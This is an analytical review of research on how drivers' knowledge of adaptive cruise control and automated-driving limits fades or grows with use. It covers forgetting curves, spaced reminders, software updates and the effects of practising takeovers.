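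Still, between week 4 and week 24, owners' confidence in their answers rose by nearly 5 points, while their score on the system's limits rose by only 1.4.

Carney and colleagues then used an algorithm that grouped owners whose overall scores and confidence on the final test were similar, which produced four groups. The first-test figures below are calculated from the changes they published.

| Group | Owners | Score, first → final test | Confidence, first → final test |
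|---|---|---|---|
| Strong knowledge, confident | 10 | 75% → 91% | 74% → 94% |
| Strong knowledge, less confident | 8 | 63% → 88% | 72% → 75% |
| Weak knowledge, confident | 12 | 71% → 67% | 71% → 90% |
| Weak knowledge, less confident | 7 | 63% → 52% | 62% → 71% |

The confident owners with weak knowledge were the largest group, about a third of the sample. By the end, they were almost as confident as the best-informed owners, although they scored more than 20 points lower. Carney and colleagues consider this perhaps the most worrying result. An owner who is unsure whether ACC will brake for a stopped truck may look it up or keep a foot near the pedal, but one who is wrongly certain that it will brake has no reason to do either.

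Other researchers have found such owners. In a 2020 study, Lenneman and colleagues interviewed people over six months as they learned about driver support features, and sorted them into five groups. One group, which they called "misinformed", had a poor understanding of the technology but high confidence.

### Did some owners get worse?

Both groups with weak knowledge scored lower on the final test than on the first, but the way Carney and colleagues formed the groups would produce a similar pattern even if none of these owners had forgotten anything.

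Luck affects scores on any short test. An owner may misread a statement one month and guess well the next. If researchers select the people with the lowest final scores, many of them will have been unlucky that day. Their luck on the first test was ordinary, so on average they will appear to have declined. People with high final scores will appear to have improved more than they did.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose that every owner's real knowledge improved by the same amount, about 6 points, which was the average rise in the overall score. Suppose also that the spread of scores was the same on both tests, and that the correlation between them was *r*. A group with a given final score would then have had an expected first score of

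68.6 + r × (final score − 74.9),

where 68.6 and 74.9 are the average overall scores on the first and final tests. If *r* is 0.5, the weakest group would seem to lose about 5 points and the strongest would seem to gain 14. The actual changes were a loss of 11 and a gain of 15. A less reliable test, with an *r* of 0.3, would produce an apparent loss of 10 points in the weakest group. So the calculation does not rule out real forgetting, but it can account for most of the apparent decline.

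The first-test scores support this reading. The less confident owners with strong knowledge and those with weak knowledge started with practically the same score, 63%, so only the final test separated them. Carney and colleagues report a significant difference in how the four groups' scores changed, but this is partly circular because the groups were based on final scores. It would have been safer to group owners by something other than their scores, such as how far they drove with ACC, which the researchers recorded every week.

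The objection does not apply to the rise in confidence across all 37 owners, because that comparison does not involve sorting them into groups. It also does little to weaken the finding that some owners finished the study both confident and poorly informed, although luck on the final test will have put a few people in the wrong group.

### Drivers who meet more limits

Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality*, controlled which system limits drivers encountered. Sixteen people with little or no experience of ACC read a short overview of the system, then visited a simulator four times, at least five days apart. Each drive contained five scenes. For half the drivers, three scenes presented common limits, such as fog or a line of slow traffic, and two were harmless, such as a row of billboards. For the other half, rare limits,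 such as sharp curves, a swerving vehicle or an oddly shaped cement truck, replaced the harmless scenes.

Knowledge scores rose over the four visits in both groups. Drivers who had met the rare limits averaged 8.1 out of a maximum of 15, compared with 5.8 for drivers who had met only common limits. The common-limits group took until its fourth visit to match the score that the rare-limits group had reached on its first.

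These drivers had read an overview, and their scores did not get worse. This does not necessarily contradict Beggiato, because every visit brought a new drive with new limits, which gave them much more to learn from than someone repeating one route. Pradhan and colleagues also reported only total scores, so we cannot tell whether the drivers forgot the limits they did not encounter.

The scoring makes the rise hard to interpret. The researchers multiplied each answer by a factor that depended on the driver's confidence. A driver who gave the same answers as before, but with medium instead of low confidence throughout, would double her score. Since confidence grows with use, some of the apparent learning may have been only a rise in confidence. The gap between the groups is uncertain too. Each group had only eight drivers, and they took no test before the first drive, so one group may have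 known more from the start.

Drivers who had encountered the rare limits switched ACC off in 16% of the scenes with a common limit, compared with 26% for the other group. Pradhan and colleagues could not tell whether the common limits had come to seem less serious to these drivers in comparison with the rare ones.

Drivers can correct their beliefs about a system after a single failure. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) describes an experiment with 26 people, some of whom already used ACC. Their mental models became more accurate after they experienced a failure, but their trust in the system stayed the same. In Beggiato's simulator, however, trust fell among drivers whose description of the system had left out the failures.

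### Which knowledge fades and which grows

Drivers remember the basic functions of ACC because they use them on every trip. Owners in Carney's study scored close to 90% on these functions throughout. Drivers also learn more about a limit when they encounter it, sometimes after a single encounter, but they tend to forget limits they have only read about.

Carney's rising scores are compatible with this. For example, owners might meet three of ten limits during their first six months and learn to answer questions about those three correctly 95% of the time. Their score on the other seven could then fall from 57.5% to 53.4%, and their total score would still rise to 65.9%, as it did in the study. Whether this happened is unknown, because Carney and colleagues published only total scores for the limits. They also asked owners every week about situations in which the car had behaved in a way they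 did not understand, so it might be possible to compare those reports with the individual answers.

Driving teaches the common limits, so a briefing is most useful for the rare ones, such as trouble with a motorcycle near the edge of the lane. If this account is right, a driver is most likely to have forgotten those rare limits by the time she needs to know them. She probably will not notice that she has forgotten, since her confidence has kept growing.

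The evidence that knowledge of the limits fades with use is only suggestive. Only one experiment, with 15 drivers, found this for true limits. A simulator experiment supports the finding, but there the knowledge that faded was of false limits. No larger study has contradicted the finding, but none has really tried to repeat it.

After six months, experience alone had not brought Carney's owners to the level of the better-informed group in the earlier Iowa experiment by Gaspar and colleagues. The owners scored about 75% overall, compared with 93% for that group and 66% for the less-informed group. Twenty-seven of the owners also drove through the same simulated situations as those groups. They reacted about as quickly as the better-informed drivers to a vehicle that was off-center in its lane, but more slowly to a slow motorcycle. Carney and colleagues did not test the owners' driving at the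 start, so whether their reactions had improved is unknown.

The American motoring organization AAA (2022) responded to the study by calling for new owners to be trained before they start driving. It offered a four-part plan: learn the purpose of the technology, make no assumptions about its limits, allow time for practice and never rely on it. This is reasonable advice for the first few weeks, but the plan doesn't include reviewing the limits later. The study's comparison also favors training, because Gaspar's better-informed drivers took their test soon after learning the material, and nobody checked how much of their 93% they retained six months later.

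### Retests of trained drivers

To test forgetting directly, researchers would teach drivers a list of the system's limits and question them again after months of ordinary driving. No such experiment appears to have been published.

Trimble, Baker and colleagues (2020) set out to answer a similar question in *Consumer Driving Automation System Education*. They tested 36 people in two parts to find out what they learned from existing materials and how well they retained it. Some studied only an owner's manual, while others also saw videos or animations. The participants gained at least a basic understanding of what the systems were for and how they operated, but were less sure how to activate them, what the warnings meant and when it was appropriate to use them. The study covered three car models and three sets of materials, with only four people for each combination, so differences between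 the combinations would be very hard to detect.

Zhang and colleagues retested participants too soon, and too close to an accompanied drive, to show how long knowledge lasts in everyday use.

In a better experiment, every driver would get the same briefing, and then half would drive with ACC and half without it. If both groups forgot the same amount, the cause would be time. If the ACC users forgot more about the limits they had not encountered, the cause would be their uneventful experience with the system. The researchers would need to record which limits each driver encountered and report the answers for each limit separately. Some drivers should take only one test after the briefing, at three or six months, so that earlier tests could not remind them of the limits.

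Such an experiment would also have to account for software updates, because a driver can remember her briefing perfectly and still be wrong about what the updated car can do. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) points out that updates can change a vehicle's abilities, and calls for long-term evaluations that check whether drivers recognize the changed limits.

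## Why does it fade, and when would a reminder be due?

Suppose a salesperson tells a driver in April how her ACC copes with motorcycles, and by October she has it wrong. She may have forgotten what she heard. She may remember the warning but no longer believe it, because the car has handled everything so far. Or a software update in August may have changed the car, so that what she remembers is out of date. She would answer a test question wrongly in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy.

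| Cause | State of the driver's knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | She cannot recall the limit | Review it after a gap, preferably by asking her a question |
| Uneventful drives | She recalls the warning but doubts it | Explain how rarely the problem arises, and why quiet drives prove little |
| Software update | She recalls and believes something that is no longer true | Tell her what has changed before she next drives |

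### The forgetting curve

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus studied forgetting in 1880, with himself as the only subject. He learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and learned them again. He measured the savings, the share of the original learning time that he no longer needed. If a list takes 25 minutes to learn and 20 minutes to relearn, the savings are 20%. Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*. Dros spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists.

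| Delay | Ebbinghaus | Dros |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 37% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 28% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% |
| 2 days | 28% | 23% |
| 6 days | 25% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 4% |

Ebbinghaus summarized his results with the formula

savings = 1.84 / ((log₁₀ t)^1.25 + 1.84),

where *t* is the delay in minutes. The curve drops steeply and then flattens. He lost two thirds of his savings within a day and only another 13 percentage points in the following month. Extended to six months, well beyond his data, the formula gives 18%. If drivers forgot in the same way, most of the loss would come in the first few days after the briefing.

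The shape of the curve is a better guide to how drivers forget than the exact numbers. Drivers probably forget less than this, because a warning about fog is more meaningful to them than a nonsense syllable. Individuals also differ. Dros's low figure at 31 days is partly due to the schedule, since he learned those lists early on, when he was learning faster. After a correction for this, the figure is still only 14%.

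A longer briefing would leave drivers knowing more at first, but it would not slow their forgetting. *Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences* reports that people who heard sequences of tones more times recognized more of them at first and kept about the same lead at each later test, so everyone forgot at about the same rate. This is one reason why test scores straight after a lesson can mislead. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) warns that someone who meets a high standard at the end of training may perform poorly some months later.

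Practice counteracts forgetting, but only for what the driver practices. In the power law of learning, which Beggiato's ACC users followed, *N* is the number of times a person has done a task. After 50 drives with ACC, a driver has set the speed at least 50 times. With the illustrative exponent of 0.3, setting it now takes her 31% of the effort it took at first. But she may never have come up behind a motorcycle at the edge of the lane, in which case *N* is still zero for that limit and her memory of the briefing has kept fading.

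### What Dutch drivers remember of their theory test

The best evidence on how long drivers remember what they learned concerns ordinary traffic rules. For *Predictors of long-term knowledge retention in the driver theory test*, Stefan, Heikoop and colleagues (2025) emailed all 892,367 people who had passed the Dutch car theory test between November 2019 and October 2023. About 5.8% responded, and the researchers analyzed 50,857 responses. Each person answered 20 new questions once, between three months and a little over four years after passing.

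Scores averaged 15.6 out of 20 and were lower among people who had passed longer ago. The published regression implies that people who had passed four years earlier answered about 0.9 fewer questions correctly than those who had passed three to five months earlier, after allowing for education, age, mileage and preparation.

That average decline is small because larger changes in both directions partly offset each other. Scores fell on about half the questions, including which lights a driver may use in heavy rain and how tall a child must be to travel without a child seat. They rose on others, such as the speed limit indicated by a common Dutch road sign. Stefan and colleagues suggest that driving reinforces the knowledge drivers use, while they forget isolated or counterintuitive rules. This could also explain why ACC users forgot limits they had read about but never encountered.

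One result is hard to explain by forgetting alone. Drivers had to choose whether a car or a pedestrian could go first. The correct answer was the car, although there was a stop sign and a stop line. Scores were low from the start, and among people who had passed at least nine months earlier, they were below the 50% expected from guessing. People who had only forgotten the rule would have guessed, so many of these drivers must have believed the wrong answer. Stefan and colleagues think the drivers may have learned it from everyday driving.

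The study compared different people at different delays, so it did not measure forgetting in any individual. People who replied to the email may also have known more than those who ignored it. Traffic rules are an imperfect stand-in for system limits, because drivers see other people following the rules every day.

### How long a driver can go without meeting a limit

If a limit arises on a share *p* of drives, and each drive is independent of the others, the chance of not meeting it in *n* drives is

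(1 − p)^n.

For a limit that arises on 1 drive in 50, the chance is 0.98^10, or about 82%, after 10 drives, and 36% after 50. A driver would need about 150 drives to have a 95% chance of meeting it at least once. (The frequencies here are invented, and real ones depend on the car, the roads and the weather.)

| Limit arises on | Not met after 10 drives | After 50 drives | After 500 drives |
|---|---|---|---|
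| 1 drive in 2 | 0.1% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 1 drive in 50 | 82% | 36% | Almost 0% |
| 1 drive in 500 | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Drivers don't need to be reminded of a fault that occurs every few miles. If lane centering loses track of the lane lines once every 5 miles on average, only about 5% of 15-mile trips will pass without it happening, and the driver will know about the problem by the end of her first week. By contrast, if a limit comes up on only one drive in 500 on average, more than a third of drivers will not have met it after 500 drives, which is about a year of commuting.

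Real drives are not independent. A commuter who drives west in the evening may have the low sun in her eyes every day for a few weeks and then not for months. Someone who always takes the same straight highway may never meet a sharp bend. For these drivers, the chance of not meeting a limit can stay high much longer than the formula predicts.

The same arithmetic shows how much a driver should learn from an uneventful drive. Suppose that she is 90% sure that a warning about her car is true. If it is true, the problem arises on 1 drive in 50, and if it is false, the problem never arises. After 50 quiet drives, Bayes' rule gives

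(0.9 × 0.364) / (0.9 × 0.364 + 0.1) ≈ 0.77,

so she should still be 77% sure. After 10 quiet drives, she should be 88% sure. The drivers in Beggiato's simulator, who became less watchful after a single uneventful trip, seem to have updated far too quickly.

But their reaction makes more sense if nobody had told them how rare the problem was. A driver who reads that ACC "may not work in heavy rain" could conclude that it usually fails then. One wet drive without trouble would give her a strong reason to doubt the warning. If the manual added that most wet drives go smoothly and that the failures are rare and sudden, the same drive would give her almost no reason to doubt it. Repeating the original warning would not solve this, because she already remembers it. No experiment covered here has tested whether telling drivers how often the failures happen helps.

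### Spaced reviews

Psychologists have a well-tested remedy for a driver who has forgotten a limit, which is to study the material again after a gap. Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts online, such as that Norway consumes the most spicy Mexican food in Europe. Participants practiced until they answered every question correctly once. After a gap of a few minutes to 105 days, they went through the questions twice more and saw the correct answers. They took a final test 7 to 350 days after this review.

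| Time from review to final test | Best gap before the review | Gain in recall over reviewing at once |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 10% |
| 35 days | 11 days | 59% |
| 70 days | 21 days | 111% |
| 350 days | 21 days | 77% |

All participants reviewed the same number of questions, so the gain came from the timing. The longer the knowledge had to last, the longer the best gap before the review tended to be. Reviewing too early reduced retention considerably more than reviewing too late.

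Cepeda and colleagues suggest waiting at least several months before reviewing something that must last for years. This goes beyond their data, and the equation they fitted does not support it. In that equation, the rate of forgetting after a gap of *g* days is

R = 1 + 0.092 × (ln(g + 1) − 3.453)²,

which is lowest at about 31 days. Longer gaps also reduce how much people recall immediately after the review, so the equation never puts the best gap above a month.

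Spacing helps outside the laboratory too, although less reliably. Mawson and Kang (2025), in *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning*, combined 31 classroom results and found an average benefit of 0.54 standard deviations, enough to lift a typical student above about 70% of those who had crammed. *The spacing effect stands up to big data*, which analyzes workplace training records for 10,514 people, confirms that the best gap between sessions is longer when people must remember the material for longer. But *Retrieval practice enhances learning in real primary school settings* reports no advantage from spacing, with scores of 45% for children who practiced at short intervals and 46% for those who practiced at long ones. In the closest result for drivers, from Vlakveld (cited by Stefan and colleagues), people who spread out their study of driving theory did better on delayed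 tests than those who studied it all at once.

### Asking instead of telling

A reminder can state the limit or ask the driver about it. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, compared the two approaches using short science passages. In their second experiment, 180 students spent each of four periods either reading a passage or writing down what they could remember of it, without feedback.

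| | Times they read the passage | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four reading periods | 14.2 | 83% | 40% |
| Three reading periods, one test | 10.3 | 78% | 56% |
| One reading period, three tests | 3.4 | 71% | 61% |

Students who only read did best after five minutes and worst after a week. They were also the most confident, rating how well they would remember the passage at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for students who took three tests. Rereading a warning on the dashboard could likewise make a driver more confident without helping her remember much more. That would be a problem because many poorly informed owners are already confident.

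It is well established that testing helps people remember facts. *Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits* cites average effects of 0.50 to 0.63 standard deviations. Roediger and Karpicke's students had just read the passage they were tested on, whereas a driver may have read the manual a year ago, so a quiz has to give the right answer afterwards if drivers may have picked up false beliefs.

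### Refreshers for tasks that people rarely perform

A driver has to know the system's limits and also act on them. Operators of chemical and power plants have a similar problem because automation runs the plant most of the time, and they must occasionally carry out a procedure they have not used for weeks.

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, ran three experiments with 80 engineering students each. In the first week, students spent two hours learning to start up a simulated wastewater plant, which took 13 steps in a set order and had a time limit of three or four minutes. In the second week, three groups had a refresher of about 30 minutes and a fourth had none. In the third week, everyone started the plant again without help. The steps were fixed in one experiment, depended partly on a temperature in another, and had to run alongside a second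 sequence in the last.

The table shows the average number of mistakes in the third week, as a share of the maximum possible.

| Refresher | Fixed steps | Steps depending on temperature | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |
| Four practice start-ups, with the manual | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| One start-up as a test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Written exercises | 42% | 60% | 43% |

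At the end of the original training, the groups had averaged between 11% and 27%, so performance got much worse over two weeks without practice. Practice roughly halved the mistakes compared with no refresher. When Frank and Kluge combined the three experiments, practice was also significantly better than the test, so they did not reproduce the testing effect. But the comparison is unfair to testing, because the practice group started the plant four times and the test group only once.

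In *Counteracting skill decay*, Kluge and Frank (2014) tested knowledge and skill separately in two earlier experiments with 68 people each. They found that practicing or demonstrating the procedure preserved the skill. Mental rehearsal and a test of procedural knowledge preserved what people knew, but their performance still declined moderately. A question on the car's screen might therefore help a driver remember that ACC can miss a motorcycle, but might not make her any quicker to brake for one.

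The comparison with driving has limits. Braking and steering are much simpler than a 13-step start-up, and most drivers do both every day. But they rarely practice noticing that the automation needs help and taking over from it. Frank and Kluge also caution that their results apply to weeks without practice, not months or years.

### When an update changes the car

If the car has changed since the original briefing, a reminder of that briefing can do harm by strengthening the driver's memory of information that is no longer true. A quiz that marks the old answer correct would be worse. Reminders have to match the software running in the car.

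Traffic rules are a rough parallel because they also change after people have learned them. ViaStrada's *Driver competency and knowledge over time* (2026), a New Zealand study, reports limited evidence that drivers lose knowledge over the years, but the drivers it surveyed understood newer rules and signs less well than older ones. The authorities had announced some of these changes with major campaigns and others with very little information. The study concludes that brief, targeted refreshers can help people retain information, but finds no strong link between such refreshers and safety.

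A software update can make a driver's knowledge of the system out of date. If the update removes a limit, she may brake when she doesn't need to, which is usually a minor problem. If it adds a limit or changes when the car hands back control, she may wait for a response that never comes. She should get a message about the second kind of change before her first drive with the new software, however recently she had her last reminder.

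The message should also mention the old behavior. According to a theory of memory that Frank and Kluge describe, people forget because related information competes with what they have learned and blocks access to it, and the memory itself is rarely lost. A rule that a driver has used for a year competes strongly with a new one, so "the car no longer slows for bends" is likely to work better than a new list of everything the car can do.

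### When a reminder would be due

None of these studies establishes how long to wait before reminding drivers, so any schedule is a guess based on other kinds of learning, though the evidence does suggest where to start.

Beggiato's advice to give most of the help during the first drives still holds. After that, reminders should focus on limits that are both rare and dangerous. A rare limit does not need a reminder if the car reliably warns the driver early enough to respond.

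Someone who makes ten drives a week would wait five weeks on average to meet a limit that comes up once in 50 drives, and 50 weeks for one that comes up once in 500. These waits happen to match two of the delays that Cepeda and colleagues tested, for which the best gaps between first study and review were 11 and 21 days. If drivers remember system limits the way people remember trivia, the first review would be due two or three weeks after the briefing. Later reviews could be further apart, but the experiment included only one review, so it doesn't show how far.

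One reason to schedule reminders earlier for the most dangerous limits is that a driver can meet them on any day, including just before a reminder. In a memory experiment, forgetting before the review does no harm because only the final test counts. A review after one week may be less efficient than one after three weeks, but it leaves the driver unprepared for less time.

The timing of a reminder should also depend on how often someone drives, not only on the time since training. Drivers forget a warning as time passes, but they come to doubt it as uneventful drives add up. A taxi driver might need to hear again within days that uneventful drives do little to show the warning was wrong, while for someone who drives once a month, forgetting is the greater risk. If the car can tell that a driver has just dealt with one of the system's limits, it can postpone the reminder about that limit.

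The best time to remind drivers of some limits is just before they matter. Stefan and colleagues suggest printing the height rule on the child seat so that parents need not memorize it. Similarly, a car could remind the driver of its limits in fog when fog is forecast. This works only for conditions that the car can predict, so drivers would still have to remember the limit involving motorcycles.

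## Does going through takeovers repeatedly make later ones better?

Drivers also learn from experiencing takeovers, even without instruction. In simulators, people usually respond sooner to their second takeover request than to their first, and those who avoid a crash brake less sharply and maneuver faster. It is less clear whether they crash less often, or whether the improvement lasts until the next takeover, which on the road may be months away.

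### Did briefed drivers forget, or did the others catch up?

Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki (2021), in *How Does Explanation-Based Knowledge Influence Driver Take-Over in Conditional Driving Automation?*, tested how much people need to know before they first use Level 3 automation. Itoh, in *Effects of system information on drivers' behavior in transition*, gives more detail on what is evidently the same experiment. It involved 100 drivers, half of them aged 50 or under and half 60 or over, in five groups of 20. Each group received a fuller briefing than the one before:

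- that the system drives itself on expressways
- that the driver will sometimes have to take over
- what the takeover request looks like
- some situations that lead to a request, such as approaching an exit
- every such situation that the driver might encounter.

Everyone then completed 11 short drives in a simulator while doing the same odd-circle task that Beggiato used. Three drives contained no takeover request. In the other eight, the driver had about ten seconds after the request before the automation switched off.

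At the first takeover request, knowing some typical situations raised the share of drivers who took over successfully from 55% to 95%. With 20 drivers in a group, that is an increase from 11 drivers to 19, and the margin of error on the 40-point gain is about 24 points. Knowing about the request itself cut the average response time from 5.48 to 3.62 seconds. The benefit of the briefing shrank as drivers went through more requests, but it did not disappear.

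Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, attribute the shrinking benefit of a briefing to forgetting. They write that drivers easily forget what they learned after a few takeover requests, and they argue for continuous education in the car. But the benefit is the difference between drivers who had the briefing and drivers who did not, so it can also shrink because the drivers without the briefing improve.

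| | First request | Later request, if briefed drivers forgot | Later request, if the others caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefed | 95% | 65% | 95% |
| Not briefed | 55% | 55% | 85% |
| Gap | 40 points | 10 points | 10 points |

Itoh's results suggest that drivers with less briefing caught up. Experience raised the success rate in some of the groups, though less among older drivers. A closed lane hidden by the vehicle ahead came up twice, as the second event and the ninth. At the ninth event, drivers generally got their hands on the wheel before the automation switched off, including, Itoh notes, those with the fullest briefing. If those drivers had been losing the benefit of their briefing, they should have done worse at the ninth event than at the second.

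Matsuo and colleagues also cite the experiment by Ebnali and colleagues as evidence of forgetting. In that experiment too, the drivers with less training caught up as they went through more takeovers.

The experiment is poor evidence of whether the briefed drivers forgot what they had been told. The 11 drives took only about half an hour in total, which is too short for much forgetting to show. The researchers also measured takeovers, not memory, so a driver could have forgotten half the list and still responded well because the earlier requests had taught her what to do.

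The two explanations support different policies. If briefed drivers forget within a few takeovers, the car should keep repeating the briefing. If unbriefed drivers instead catch up, they can get much of the briefing's benefit from a few takeovers, and the briefing matters most for the first one. Itoh concludes that drivers should practice takeovers, even if only in a simulator, as well as learn facts. But the first real takeover may come months after the briefing, so there is still reason to remind drivers in the meantime.

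### Faster reactions

The largest body of evidence on practice is about speed. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, all using automation of Level 2 or higher. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over across 520 experimental conditions. In studies that compared the first takeover with the second, the second was 1.00 second faster on average. That is a large effect, considering that holding a phone or other device slowed drivers by 1.33 seconds.

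Some of the gain probably comes from drivers expecting another request. In a few of the studies, drivers could anticipate a request, for instance because requests followed a schedule or the weather was getting worse, and they responded about half a second sooner than drivers who could not. Someone who has just been through a takeover in a laboratory has good reason to expect another, but a commuter whose last takeover was three months ago has little reason to expect one on any particular day.

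Average takeover times also leave out drivers who never respond to the request, so the average can improve even if just as many drivers miss it.

Faster takeovers are not always better. The meta-analysis covers only takeover time, and Zhang and colleagues point out that several studies found fast but dangerous responses, with violent braking or steering. Drivers who have more time tend to use it, for example to check their mirrors. *Improving Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Yao, 2021) compared sudden system failures with limits that the car announced earlier. Drivers responded significantly faster to the sudden failures but generally steered better when they had more warning.

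Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier analysis by Gold, Happee and Bengler, which also found that repetition helped to predict takeover time, as did traffic density and the time available. The analysis pooled six simulator experiments, and in all of them drivers had to take over because two crashed vehicles blocked the lane. Drivers who met that scene again knew what they would see when they looked up, so the result may be weak evidence about unfamiliar situations.

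### Smoother maneuvers, but no fewer crashes

*Getting back in the loop* (Portron, Perrotte and colleagues, 2024) measured control and crashes as well as speed. In a driving simulator, 52 students watched *Aquaman* while Level 3 automation drove them along a highway. After 5, 15, 45 or 60 minutes, depending on the group, the car issued a takeover request because the vehicle ahead was braking hard. A driver who did nothing would hit it after 8.3 seconds. After a ten-minute break, everyone repeated the drive with the same length of automation and the same braking vehicle.

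| | First drive | Second drive |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who crashed | 6 of 52 | 8 of 52 |
| Average time to take over | 3.8 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Hardest braking, on average | 7.6 m/s² | 5.4 m/s² |
| Average time until the car had moved furthest sideways | 11.2 seconds | 7.0 seconds |

(The crash counts are calculated from the published percentages, assuming 13 drivers in each group. The takeover times are simple averages of the four groups.)

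Practice changed how people handled the car. On the first drive, some braked hard, hesitated and only then changed lanes. On the second, they tended to brake lightly and change lanes immediately, and they differed less from one another.

Takeover times hardly changed, which seems to conflict with the meta-analysis. One likely reason is that the drivers had already done two takeovers while getting used to the simulator, so the table compares their third takeover with their fourth. Under the power law of learning, with the same illustrative exponent of 0.3 as before, a second attempt takes 19% less time than the first, but a fourth takes only 8% less than the third. On a takeover of 3.8 seconds, 8% is 0.3 seconds, which a study of this size could easily miss. Drivers who had spent 45 or 60 minutes in automation did act sooner after looking at the road, taking 2.5 seconds on the second drive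 compared with 3.0 on the first.

The crashes are more worrying. Six people crashed on the first drive and eight on the second, but nobody crashed on both, so all eight had avoided the same vehicle at most a little over an hour earlier. The lack of repeat crashes is only weak evidence that the first six learned from crashing, because only about one driver would be expected to crash twice by chance.

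Portron and colleagues checked the videos of the drivers who crashed. Two had been extremely drowsy, both on the first drive. The rest had been absorbed in the film and had not reacted to the request. This explains how control could improve without crashes becoming rarer. Practice taught drivers what to do once they had looked up, but the drivers who crashed on the second drive had not responded at all.

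The researchers excluded everyone who crashed from the braking and steering figures, so these overstate how well drivers performed in both drives. The second-drive averages cover only the 44 people who did not crash. The event was also identical both times, so part of the improvement may come from knowing that event. Portron and colleagues conclude that repetition alone does not reliably improve performance and that drivers may need specific training.

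Other measures of control show smaller gains. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) examined successive discretionary takeovers, which drivers were not obliged to make. Drivers' speed control became only marginally steadier with repetition, and their sideways control stayed about the same. Their average speed fell on the second takeover and rose again slightly from the third, which might reflect learning or just growing confidence.

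Coached practice has done somewhat better at improving steering. Yao taught drivers to stay calm when they heard the takeover request, check the traffic carefully and then take over smoothly. Some drivers trained all at once and others in separate sessions. Both schedules significantly reduced the sharpest turn of the steering wheel and helped drivers hold their lane slightly more steadily. But the training combined practice with advice, so the results do not show what practice alone would have achieved.

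### What one failure teaches

A takeover can also teach a driver about the system. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues had 26 people drive a simulator once with ACC and once without it. Both times, they encountered a stationary vehicle in their lane. The drivers' mental models of ACC became more accurate after it failed, but their trust in it stayed the same.

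The risk of a collision was higher with ACC than without it, even for people who already used the system, so everyday experience with it had not removed the danger. Among these users, the safety margin a driver kept was strongly correlated with their beliefs about what ACC would do in that situation, while their trust in the system made no detectable difference to the margin.

This makes the unchanged trust less alarming. If beliefs about a specific situation guide behavior, a driver who now knows that ACC can miss a stationary vehicle may brake sooner next time, even if she trusts the system as much as before. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the drivers experienced the ACC failure only once. Unchanged trust could still matter, for example if it encourages her to look away from the road.

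After a single failure, drivers correct their beliefs about the limit that caused it, so they should learn more from varied failures than from the same one repeated. The experiment by Pradhan and colleagues, described earlier, gives this some support, because drivers who also encountered rare limits scored higher on knowledge of ACC. But it measured understanding, not how well drivers took over.

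Pradhan and colleagues suggest targeted exposure to difficult situations when people start using a system, but add that arranging this on real roads may be neither practical nor safe. A simulator can present an oddly shaped truck on request, without the risk of a crash.

### Does practice carry over to a different takeover?

Some parts of a takeover are always the same, like looking up and finding the wheel and pedals, while others depend on the situation, such as whether to brake or change lanes and which mirror matters most. Practice plausibly transfers well for the first kind and poorly for the second. However, most of the experiments above repeated one event or reported an average over several, so they cannot separate the two.

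Portron's practice session gives a hint about the parts that stay the same. In its two takeovers, drivers had 4.95 seconds to respond to a stopped police car and 3 seconds to respond to a pickup truck in the middle of a crossroads, and nobody crashed. Shortly afterwards, six of them hit the braking vehicle on the highway, although they had 8.3 seconds.

The new event was different, but it also came after a much longer period of automated driving. In the practice session, the requests came after 30 seconds and about three and a half minutes, and drivers knew they were there to learn the takeover procedure. On the main drives, some had been watching a film for an hour. Since the videos suggest missed requests and drowsiness, the most likely problem is that a few minutes of practice had not prepared drivers to break off from an absorbing film. The crashes are weak evidence of whether their braking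 and steering skills had transferred.

Drivers seem to apply facts from a briefing to situations it did not cover. Zhou and colleagues found that drivers who had been told about typical situations took over better than drivers who had been told about all situations, even in critical situations or ones that their briefing had left out. Perhaps a few examples are easier to remember and generalize from than a complete list. That would help designers of short briefings and practice sessions, which cannot cover everything.

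There is a clearer gap between answering a request and noticing a problem without one. Itoh also describes a later simulator experiment in which drivers went through ten events that needed their intervention. In two of them, the car failed to detect traffic cones in the lane and issued no request. Many drivers failed to respond properly, whether the researchers had explained the system's limits as things it cannot do or as scenes in which it struggles. The researchers had not told them which objects the car might miss. Still, responding to requests throughout the session evidently did not prepare many of them to act without one.

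That distinction matters most at Level 2. Practice with takeover requests may help drivers respond faster to a chime but do nothing to prepare them for ACC accelerating in a bend without warning.

### Nine takeovers in one session, or one in six months

Laboratory takeovers come much closer together than real ones. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), researchers at Delft University of Technology gave each driver a ten-minute practice drive and then nine takeover requests, each between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation had switched on. If a driver on the road hypothetically received one request every two months, the ninth would come 16 months after the first.

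The researchers wanted to compare traffic densities and side tasks, not imitate everyday driving, and learning during the experiment would have distorted the comparison. They included a practice drive partly to reduce this effect, and they varied the order of the takeovers so that any remaining learning would not favor one condition. These methods were sound for that purpose, but the resulting averages mostly describe people who have just practiced.

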